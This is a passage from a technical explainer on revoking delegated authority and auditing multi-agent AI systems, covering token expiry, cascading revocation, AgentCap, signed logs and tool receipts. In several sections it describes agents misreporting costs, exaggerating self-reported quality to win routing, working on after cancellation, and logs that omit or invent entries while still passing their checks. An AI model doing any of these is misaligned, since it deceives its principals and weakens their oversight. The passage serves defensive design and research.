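Suppose the specialist receives a 30-minute search token at 23:40, and Alice cancels the task at 23:45. When the specialist calls the search tool again at 23:46, its token still passes every check described so far. The signature covers claims that the authorization server fixed at 23:40, and Alice can't change them later. To refuse the call, the tool needs information showing that the call depends on Alice's approval and that she has withdrawn it. The tool also needs the age of that information, so *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for shared agent infrastructure, attaches the source, time and freshness of the status information to each verification result.

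Cancelling a task does not by itself withdraw anyone's authority. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that cancellation in MCP and A2A is cooperative, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has stopped. OAuth's token revocation procedure guarantees only that the token named in the request becomes invalid. The server may also revoke related tokens, but tokens that other agents obtained by exchange may still work.

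| Method | When the tool starts refusing | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | When the current token runs out | Frequent renewals for every agent | Calls succeed until then |
| Asking the authorization server | At the next call | A network request for each call | An outage stops all calls, or lets them through unchecked |
| Revocation list | When the tool's copy includes the withdrawal | Distributing updates to every tool | The copy is out of date |
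| Withdrawal that spreads from parent to child | When it reaches the child's record | A record of who delegated to whom | It stops too many agents or too few |

The Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived access tokens, and the Agent Identity Protocol also relies on short lifetimes for temporary agents. A three-hour task would need six 30-minute tokens or ninety 2-minute ones.

Asking the server works only if it answers status queries, and the token exchange server described in Airlock's *Token Exchange service overview* supports neither these nor revocation. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agent systems, recommends short grants and online checks for high-risk operations. It would also record the longest acceptable revocation delay in each delegation. Alice's mail tool could then check before sending each message, while the search tool could accept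 an answer up to two minutes old.

### How long a cancelled token works

If the search tool checks only the token itself, the specialist can keep searching until 00:10, which is 25 minutes after Alice cancelled. At one search a minute, it could make 25 more searches. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest budgeting for a worst case:

```
calls after withdrawal = call rate × (token lifetime + propagation delay)
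```

If the cancellation reached the authorization server two minutes late, the server could issue a new 30-minute token just before it arrived. At one search per minute, the specialist could then make 30 + 2 = 32 searches after the cancellation.

Delegation can extend this period much further. Suppose the server does not recheck Alice's approval when it exchanges a token. The specialist could obtain a 30-minute token for the translator a minute before its own token expires, and the translator could later do the same for an agent that reads charts.

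| Token | Issued | Expiry without a limit | Expiry if a child may not outlive its parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's | 23:40 | 00:10 | 00:10 |
| Translator's | 00:09 | 00:39 | 00:10 |
| Chart reader's | 00:38 | 01:08 | Not issued, because the translator's token has expired |

Without the limit, Alice's agents can keep searching for 83 minutes after she cancels, and each further exchange of this kind adds 29 minutes. The limit reduces this to 25 minutes, however many agents join. *The Agent Operating System* includes this rule. The drawback is that the translator gets a token with only one minute left, so a long task needs a new grant from Alice's authorization server. The server can then check whether she still wants the work done.

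Thales' *OAuth Token Exchange* describes a product that caps a new token's lifetime at that of the original. But if someone revokes an original token that an agent obtained in its own name, the tokens issued in exchange for it remain valid.

This is compatible with the token exchange standard. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event, after which changes to one token need not affect the other. They say that passing on a revocation may be desirable, but leave it to each implementation. To pass one on, a server must record which tokens were issued from which and be able to notify the tools that accept them, and the standard requires neither.

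#### Refreshing after a withdrawal

Jones and colleagues allow a server to issue a refresh token after an exchange if the client needs access when the original credential is no longer valid, for example because the user has left. Long agent tasks fit this description. The July 2026 version of MCP documents how clients can request refresh tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, presents this as support for long-lived workflows.

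When the specialist refreshes its access token, OAuth does not require it to present Alice's token or its own actor token again. The server may check only that the refresh token is valid. If access tokens last 10 minutes and the refresh token lasts a day, the specialist could keep searching until the next evening.

A February 2026 proposal to the OAuth working group, made during its debate about false delegation chains, offered a remedy. When a client refreshes a token that came from an exchange, the server should check the delegation again, including whether the approvals further up the chain are still active. The specialist's next refresh would then fail, ending its access within 10 minutes. For tokens already in use, the proposal suggested short lifetimes, revocation notices between servers, or tools that check the full chain at each request.

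Checking Alice's approval when the agent refreshes its token is a good minimum because the agent has to contact the server then anyway. But the server needs a record that links the refresh token to her approval. If the research company runs the server, that company also needs a way to find out that Alice has withdrawn her approval at her own company.

#### Replay

A thief who copied the specialist's token at 23:42 could replay it (present it again) until 00:10, even if Alice never cancelled anything. The tool could refuse any token it had already accepted, but it would have to remember each used token's identifier until that token expired. If there were several copies of the tool, they would need to share this record, or each copy would accept the token once.

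### When a revocation notice does not arrive

An authorization server can notify tools when authority is withdrawn, instead of waiting for them to ask. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when a notice is received but not passed on to every tool's gateway. They used Keycloak, an open-source identity server, and eight gateways in front of tools. Keycloak sent each notice to two receivers, each responsible for informing four gateways. The researchers then blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways.

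Both receivers acknowledged and stored the notice, so Keycloak recorded a successful delivery. But the four isolated gateways admitted all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and each call created a file or a database entry. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. The 49.8% failure rate comes from how the researchers divided the calls, so it doesn't measure how often revocation fails in practice. In a smaller test, an agent that could react to each result made 344 calls after an incomplete revocation, and 145 of them changed something. When revocation worked, the gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later calls.

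The paper divides revocation into six stages. The issuer records the withdrawal and queues a notice, the receiver acknowledges the notice and stores it, every gateway enforces it, and no further effects occur. Records from the first four stages can't confirm the last two, because they would be the same if a gateway never received the notice. Alice's orchestrator should therefore not tell her that access has ended until the gateways have confirmed it.

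Repairing missed notices also adds message traffic. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways with 20% of notices suppressed, a system that sent notices and repaired the missed ones admitted an average of 0.9 stale calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for gateways that periodically read a shared log. At 50% suppression, the repair system admitted only 1.7, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, compared with 6.0 for the log, and exceeded the researchers' overhead limit.

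Even a prompt notice of withdrawal can arrive after a tool has accepted the work. A search tool might queue a long search at 23:44 and run it at 23:50. Zhu and Wang tested such delayed effects. The tool's side accepted the late effect in two runs that used only cancellation and in a third that also stopped new grants of authority. It refused the effect in four runs with a "fence", a rule at the tool that rejects anything relying on the withdrawn grant. The search tool should therefore check Alice's approval both when it accepts a search and when it runs it. The tests used no outside services. A fence also cannot undo anything that happened before the tool installed it.

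### Withdrawing a delegation and those below it

Cascading revocation means that withdrawing a parent agent's authority also withdraws its children's. MacGuire (2026), in *xChk*, describes a working identity provider that does this for agents and their descendants. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another method, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a parent must regularly prove that it is still active. If the proofs stop, its children lose their authority within a limited time. This protects against a lost revocation notice, but a network fault at the parent could also stop legitimate work.

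A simple cascade stops too much work when two agents delegate to the same agent. Suppose Alice also has a newsletter assistant that uses the same specialist. If she withdraws the orchestrator's delegation, the cascade would also stop the specialist's work for the newsletter. A cascade limited to the research company's records would also miss the translator if it belongs to another company.

In *VERA*, Liu and colleagues define the agents that should lose authority as those with no other route to it:

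```
agents to stop = agents reachable before withdrawal − agents reachable after it
```

The experiment replayed 1,960 withdrawals of authority in workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. A simple cascade wrongly stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases where a second route still authorized it. A cascade confined to one organization missed at least one agent in all 880 cases that crossed a boundary. The formula was right every time because it also defined the correct answer. These were controlled workflows, so the counts do not show how common either error is in practice.

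The effects of simultaneous withdrawals must be calculated together. If Alice withdraws both the orchestrator's and the newsletter assistant's delegations, calculating each withdrawal separately would leave the specialist authorized through the other route, even though it has no route left.

The formula determines whether an agent keeps any authority, not whether a particular call may continue. The specialist may keep working on the newsletter, but it should not use its authority for the newsletter to finish the research Alice cancelled. Zhu and Wang address this by requiring work to switch explicitly to another grant that is sufficient by itself.

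### AgentCap

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) checks revocation along the whole chain at every call. A policy engine outside the model approves each proposed call and issues a signed token for one action on one resource. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. The new token's budget and expiry may not exceed those of the token it came from, and the number of delegations left must fall at each hop.

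If the translator held such a token, the gateway would work backwards from it:

1. It checks the specialist's signature on the translator's token, compares the token's limits with a record of the specialist's limits at the time of delegation, and checks for revocation.
2. It makes the same checks on the specialist's token, which the orchestrator signed.
3. It checks whether anyone has revoked the orchestrator's token, and verifies the policy engine's signature on it.

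If Alice's cancellation revokes the orchestrator's token, the translator's next call fails at the third step. Nobody has to find the translator or revoke its token separately. The gateway runs its checks again for every call, so a successful check at 23:44 does not authorize a call at 23:46. It also checks which agent is presenting the token and how many calls remain, which limits replay.

AgentCap can also revoke tokens automatically. Each agent has a trust score that falls after a refused request or a suspicious result. By default, an agent loses permission to change data after two such events in a row, and all its permissions after three.

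The median time to check a three-level chain was 151.4 microseconds. The gateway rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-5.4, the success rate of prompt injection attacks fell from 33.2% to zero, and success on ordinary tasks fell by 7.2 percentage points. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1%, and success on ordinary tasks fell by 3.1 points. None of these results measures how quickly a withdrawal takes effect. The developers tested revocation within a suite of 593 software tests, which is evidence that the code works as designed, but not that a withdrawal would reach many gateways in time.

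Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run organizations to future work. For Alice's task, the gateway would need current revocation records from both companies, and a request to the other company could take far longer than 151 microseconds.

### Which grants a system must remember

Each AgentCap token has one parent, so the gateway has only one route to check. When an agent can receive access through several routes, a list of who currently has access is not enough to determine who should still have it after a withdrawal. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines what else a system must record.

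Suppose the specialist can search only because the orchestrator delegated that permission. If Alice withdraws the orchestrator's authority, the specialist should lose access too. But if Alice has also authorized the specialist directly, it should keep access. Before the withdrawal, the list of permitted agents is the same in both cases, so a system that saved only the list could not distinguish them.

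Choi and colleagues prove that if nobody can withdraw a grant, the system needs about one bit per agent for each permission, to record whether the agent has it. If people can withdraw grants, the system must record which direct grants exist, and there are N² possible grants among N agents. For 20 agents, that means about 400 bits per permission instead of 20. A database can easily store this, but a short summary can easily omit the one grant that later matters.

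Memory grows with N² under either rule for withdrawn grants. Under one rule, the orchestrator's grant to the specialist stays on record and becomes active again if Alice restores the orchestrator's authority. Under the other, a cascading rule, the system deletes that grant, and the orchestrator has to delegate again. Allowing each agent only one parent reduces the growth to about N log N, but the specialist could not then hold authority from both Alice and the orchestrator.

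The researchers also tested whether language models could keep track of grants. They wrote pairs of cases with the same current permissions, the same later withdrawal and the same question, but opposite correct answers. A model passed a pair only if it answered both cases correctly. GPT-5.6 passed 30 of 32 pairs when given the full history. It passed none when given a 256-token summary, which was inevitable because the two cases in each pair had identical summaries.

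Another test had models update their own notes, limited to 1,024 tokens, as grants changed. Qwen passed 57 of 96 pairs using its notes and 94 using an exact record of the grants. Gemma passed 61 using its notes and 88 using the exact record. The exact record always fitted within the limit, so lack of space does not explain the difference. Some notes left out a necessary grant, and in other cases the model answered incorrectly even though its notes were good enough.

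It is therefore safer to keep the record outside the model and have a gate check it before each action. Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in each of two sets of 128 runs. All eight took effect in the set where the check was only advisory, and none did in the set where the gate enforced it. However, Choi and colleagues tested the gate only with an accurate record, not with an outdated one like the four gateways had when Keycloak's notice never reached them.

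## Recording what the call did

The specialist's search for "climate policy trends" succeeds at 23:41:07. The authorization server set the access token's contents before the search ran, so the token does not contain what the search returned or what it cost. Anyone who wants to know this the next morning needs records made around the time of the call.

A person who wants to contest what agents did needs to know what each agent received and returned, as well as which agents were involved. Patil gives the example of a benefits claim that passes from one agency's agent to a contractor's agent, a medical database and a second agency's agent. The last agent recommends refusal because of a misinterpreted laboratory value. A complete delegation chain would name every agent involved, but a reviewer couldn't find the mistake from the names alone.

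### Joining the logs

Four programs might each have recorded part of Alice's task:

```
orchestrator          23:35:02  task 12   gave "climate policy trends" to research-specialist
authorization server  23:40:00  token 88  issued to research-specialist, for alice
search tool           23:41:07  token 88  "climate policy trends", success, 30 cents
specialist            23:41:09  job 9054  search complete, 3 cents
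```

The authorization server and the tool both recorded the token's identifier, so a reviewer can reliably match their log entries. But "task 12" and "job 9054" each appear in only one log. The reviewer has to match those entries by time and wording, which becomes guesswork if Bob's agents ran the same search a minute later.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a shared trace identifier. Each party keeps its own records, and every record includes this identifier and a reference to the event that led to the one recorded. The tool records the request as it arrived, rather than relying on the agent's account of it. The identifier can be sent in the access token or in a separate HTTP header. A signed token is safer because the specialist can't alter it, whereas it could replace the identifier in an unprotected header with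 the one for Bob's task. The specialist could still use Alice's token for a search that Bob wanted.

In Patil's system, each token contains a hash of its parent, so an auditor can trace an action back to the person who authorized it. This depends on one trusted service that stores all the tokens, and Alice's company and the research company would have to agree on that service.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a teaching example, with invented records, of what happens when a join fails. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For emails with attachments, the firm's policy requires an approved authorization-server grant that names the recipient and the attachment.

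| Email | What the logs contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | The agent, server and mail gateway logs agree, and the server recorded a person's approval | Met the policy |
| Second | The agent logged a click on "confirm", but the server's complete log has no grant | Broke the policy |
| Third | The agent's entry has no shared identifier or grant, and the server lost its log for that hour | Undecidable |
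| Fourth | The gateway delivered it, but the agent's log has no entry for it | Undecidable, since someone else may have used the account |

Calling the third email a violation would be a mistake, because a grant may have existed and disappeared with the log.

Zhao also found a gap in AIMS, the IETF draft on agent identity. The draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would show that Alice's orchestrator sent mail, but not whether the mail went to Alice or to an attacker.

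### Signed logs can be incomplete

In Zhao's example, the agent's log was signed, and each entry contained a hash of the one before. Every check succeeded even though the fourth email was missing from the log. Zhao proves that such checks cannot show that a log is complete. Suppose an agent sends two emails with permission and logs both, and in a second case also sends a third without permission and doesn't log it. The agent's log is identical in both cases, so a method that reads only that log cannot distinguish them. A log that the agent does not write, such as the mail gateway's, can distinguish them.

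In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and writes its record. They made one framework omit the model's reply from the record in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. All 28 altered records still passed the framework's own hash-chain check. None of the 16 frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

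Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. In 19 of 28 runs of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, the records lacked tool calls that the model had requested. SWE-agent had rejected the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

Dai and colleagues then kept a second record outside the agent's software, covering its messages to the model and the processes it started. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. AI models that read only the agent's own record did much worse. One noticed 49% of altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of genuine ones, while another noticed more but wrongly suspected 42% of genuine ones. The tests used short coding tasks, so the rates may differ for work like Alice's. The tool's log could still serve as a second record for her task.

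### The completion block

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) attaches the result to the token that authorized the work. After the search, the specialist may append a completion block. In Prakash's example, it contains:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Status | Completed |
| Cost | 3 cents |
| Model usage | 1,200 tokens |
| Hash of the result | A SHA-256 hash that starts with e3b0c4 |
| Verification | Reported by the agent itself |

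The orchestrator can hash the results it receives and compare that hash with the one in the block. A match shows that these are the results the block describes, but not that they are accurate or came from the search tool. The hash in Prakash's example is probably a placeholder, but its visible digits match the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. A block can therefore have a valid hash and the status "completed" even when there is no result.

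The signature ties the block to the earlier blocks, which contain Alice's approval and the orchestrator's limits, so nobody can move the report to another task. According to Prakash, the signature also identifies the agent that made the report. But if the software signs with Biscuit's temporary keys, any holder of the token, including the search tool, could have written the report.

The specialist adds the block after the call, so the block cannot authorize that call. If the specialist had searched a forbidden source, a signed report would only document the violation, and the orchestrator's approving the report afterwards would not make the search legitimate. The report is still useful for audits, for paying the specialist, and for later decisions in the same task, such as how much of Alice's money the orchestrator can still hand out.

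### Three cents or thirty

In the logs above, the specialist reported 3 cents and the tool charged 30. AIP has three levels of trust for such reports:

| Level | Who vouches for the report | Would it reveal the 30-cent charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | The specialist | No |
| Countersigned | The orchestrator, after its own check | Yes, if it sees the tool's charge |
| Third-party attested | Another agent, a human reviewer or an audit service | Yes, if that party sees the tool's charge |

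If the specialist reported 3 cents for a search that cost 30, its self-reported block would pass every check, because both amounts are below the specialist's 100-cent ceiling. After ten such searches, the specialist would have reported 30 cents and spent 300.

Countersigning is the first level at which the orchestrator could catch the difference. It can check the research by reading it, but that won't show the price. If Alice's company pays the search tool directly, the orchestrator can look up the charge and refuse to countersign. If the research company pays, the orchestrator may have only the specialist's figure.

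A third party would also miss the 30 cents unless it had the tool's billing records. Reviewing only the quality of the research would not reveal the charge. AIP makes both higher levels optional, and Prakash acknowledges that without them a dishonest agent can misstate its costs undetected.

### Choosing agents by their own reports

False reports can also affect which specialist gets the next job. If the orchestrator always picks the one with the lowest reported costs, a specialist that reports 3 cents for a 30-cent search will be chosen over one that accurately reports 20 cents.

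Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, tested a similar problem, in which agents overstate their own quality. The simulation had ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Three of them exaggerated by 0.35 to 0.45, enough to outrank the seven honest ones. A smaller test used three versions of Anthropic's Claude models on ten reasoning tasks. The weakest version, instructed to answer in one or two sentences, claimed the highest quality.

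| How the system chose an agent | Simulated quality (0–1) | Score with Claude models (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| Highest self-reported quality | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| Highest verified quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

In both tests, choosing by self-reported quality sent every task to an agent that exaggerated. The simulation gave the "verified" method the agents' true quality, so it assumed perfect verification. In the test with Claude models, verification did no better than random choice. The judge in that test was Claude Sonnet, which was also one of the models being tested.

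Self-reports did worse than random choice in only 10 of the 36 simulated settings, mostly those where at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount. Prakash's claim that this paradox "emerges reliably" when dishonest agents are present is therefore too strong. Self-reports can be useful when most agents are honest, but a system that always picks the best claim gives dishonest agents a reason to exaggerate.

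The experiments tested claims that agents made before a task, not reports of what they had done. The same incentive arises if the orchestrator chooses its next specialist based on completion reports. Prakash suggests labelling each claim by its source, so that a system can give more weight to performance that it has measured itself or that an outside party has verified. Alice's orchestrator could likewise compare specialists by the amounts the tools charged.

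Prakash also proposes delegation contracts that set a budget, and the delegating agent checks usage against it when the work comes back. In one example, an agent with a limit of 6,000 tokens (units of text that the model processes) uses 8,200, and the check detects the overrun. As Prakash notes, agents can misreport their usage, so a dishonest agent could report 5,900 and pass.

### Who should sign the record

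| Signer | What it can observe | Who could falsify the record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | What the agent requested and received | The company that runs the agent |
| A gateway | The calls that pass through it and its own decisions | The company that runs the gateway |
| The tool | The request, its own response and the price | The tool's owner |

#### The agent's software or a gateway

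In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the model makes each tool call and signs a receipt with a key the model does not have. The model therefore cannot invent a search and produce a valid receipt for it. But the research company runs the specialist's software and could sign a false receipt.

*Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses a proxy outside the agent's process, and its receipts record the arguments, a hash of the output, and whether the call ran and succeeded. In *CATP* (2026), a local checkpoint signs its authorization decisions, but the paper acknowledges that a receipt can't prove that the host computer was honest or ran things in the stated order. These records are therefore good evidence against an agent, but weaker evidence against a company that runs both the agent and the system recording it.

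#### The tool

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the tool signs a receipt. The receipt contains hashes of the request and the response, the time, and whether the call succeeded, failed or was denied. The tool encrypts the receipt with a public key from the access token, so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in an append-only public log. Excluding network delays, creating a receipt on a laptop took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28.

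Sello suits a direct call better than a delegation chain. To find a receipt, the owner searches the log for a hash of the exact token that the tool received. If the specialist obtained that token by exchange, Alice's company may never have had a copy. The research company would have to send Alice's company the token or its hash, and each exchange would have to preserve the encryption key.

A Sello receipt has no standard field for the price, though a tool can add one. *Signed Offers & Receipts*, an extension to the x402 payment protocol, is closer to what Alice's company needs. The server signs its payment terms when it asks for payment, and signs a receipt when it delivers the service. The orchestrator could refuse to countersign the specialist's report without both documents. The 30-cent offer would show that the 3-cent claim was false, and would also prevent the tool from raising the price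 afterwards.

Signed receipts do not guarantee a complete record. Figuera points out that agents leave no receipts when they use tools that don't participate, and that a log could return only ten of twenty receipts without failing any check. Tools also have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero. Figuera compares seven other systems and credits none of them with signing by the tool. But Figuera also describes the MCP server in one of them, Signet, as signing its responses with its own key, so the idea is less unusual than the comparison suggests.

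### No evidence, no action

Muruaga's gateway writes an entry to an append-only store before a call runs, and blocks the call if it cannot write the entry, for example because the store is unreachable. For the specialist's search, the entry contains the action, the principal and its scope, the policy version, the parameters, the decision and a hash of the previous entry.

Muruaga concludes that every executed action has a record. This holds for calls that go through the gateway, if the gateway waits for confirmation that the record was written. Checking only that the store is reachable is not enough, because the store could fail between the check and the write.

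The gateway writes the entry before the search runs, so the entry shows that the gateway permitted the search, but not that the search ran. It would look the same if the connection to the tool had failed. The gateway or the tool therefore has to add the outcome and the price in a second record.

The hashes reveal changes to earlier entries, but someone could delete the most recent ones and leave a shorter chain that still verifies. To detect this, Muruaga recommends regularly publishing the latest hash somewhere else, as well as using an append-only store.

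The rule also means an outage of the evidence store stops every agent behind the gateway. This is reasonable for payments and outgoing mail, but a company might prefer to let free searches continue.

### What detailed records reveal

The trace identifier that helps a reviewer join logs also helps outside companies link Alice's activities. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that the identifier can reveal the approximate size of a task, and that the records passed along with it can reveal the task's structure and which agents were involved earlier. They suggest using a different identifier for each service, or replacing the chain at the company's boundary with a code that only Alice's company can interpret. Either change would protect Alice's privacy, but the search tool's owner would then need her company's help to trace a call.

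Storing hashes instead of text also helps, but short queries can still be guessed. Anyone who can read the unencrypted hash of a query such as "climate policy trends" could hash likely queries and look for a match. Even in Sello, where the receipts are encrypted, the public log shows which service signed each one and when. Anyone with the access token can also find all the receipts linked to it.

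Some companies will have to keep logs anyway. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, which Zhao says will apply from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular dispute. Zhao recommends that the independent record contain only the fields needed for the decision, and that the company limit who can access it and how long it is kept. To decide between 3 and 30 cents, Alice's company needs the token's identifier, the time and the price, but not the query.
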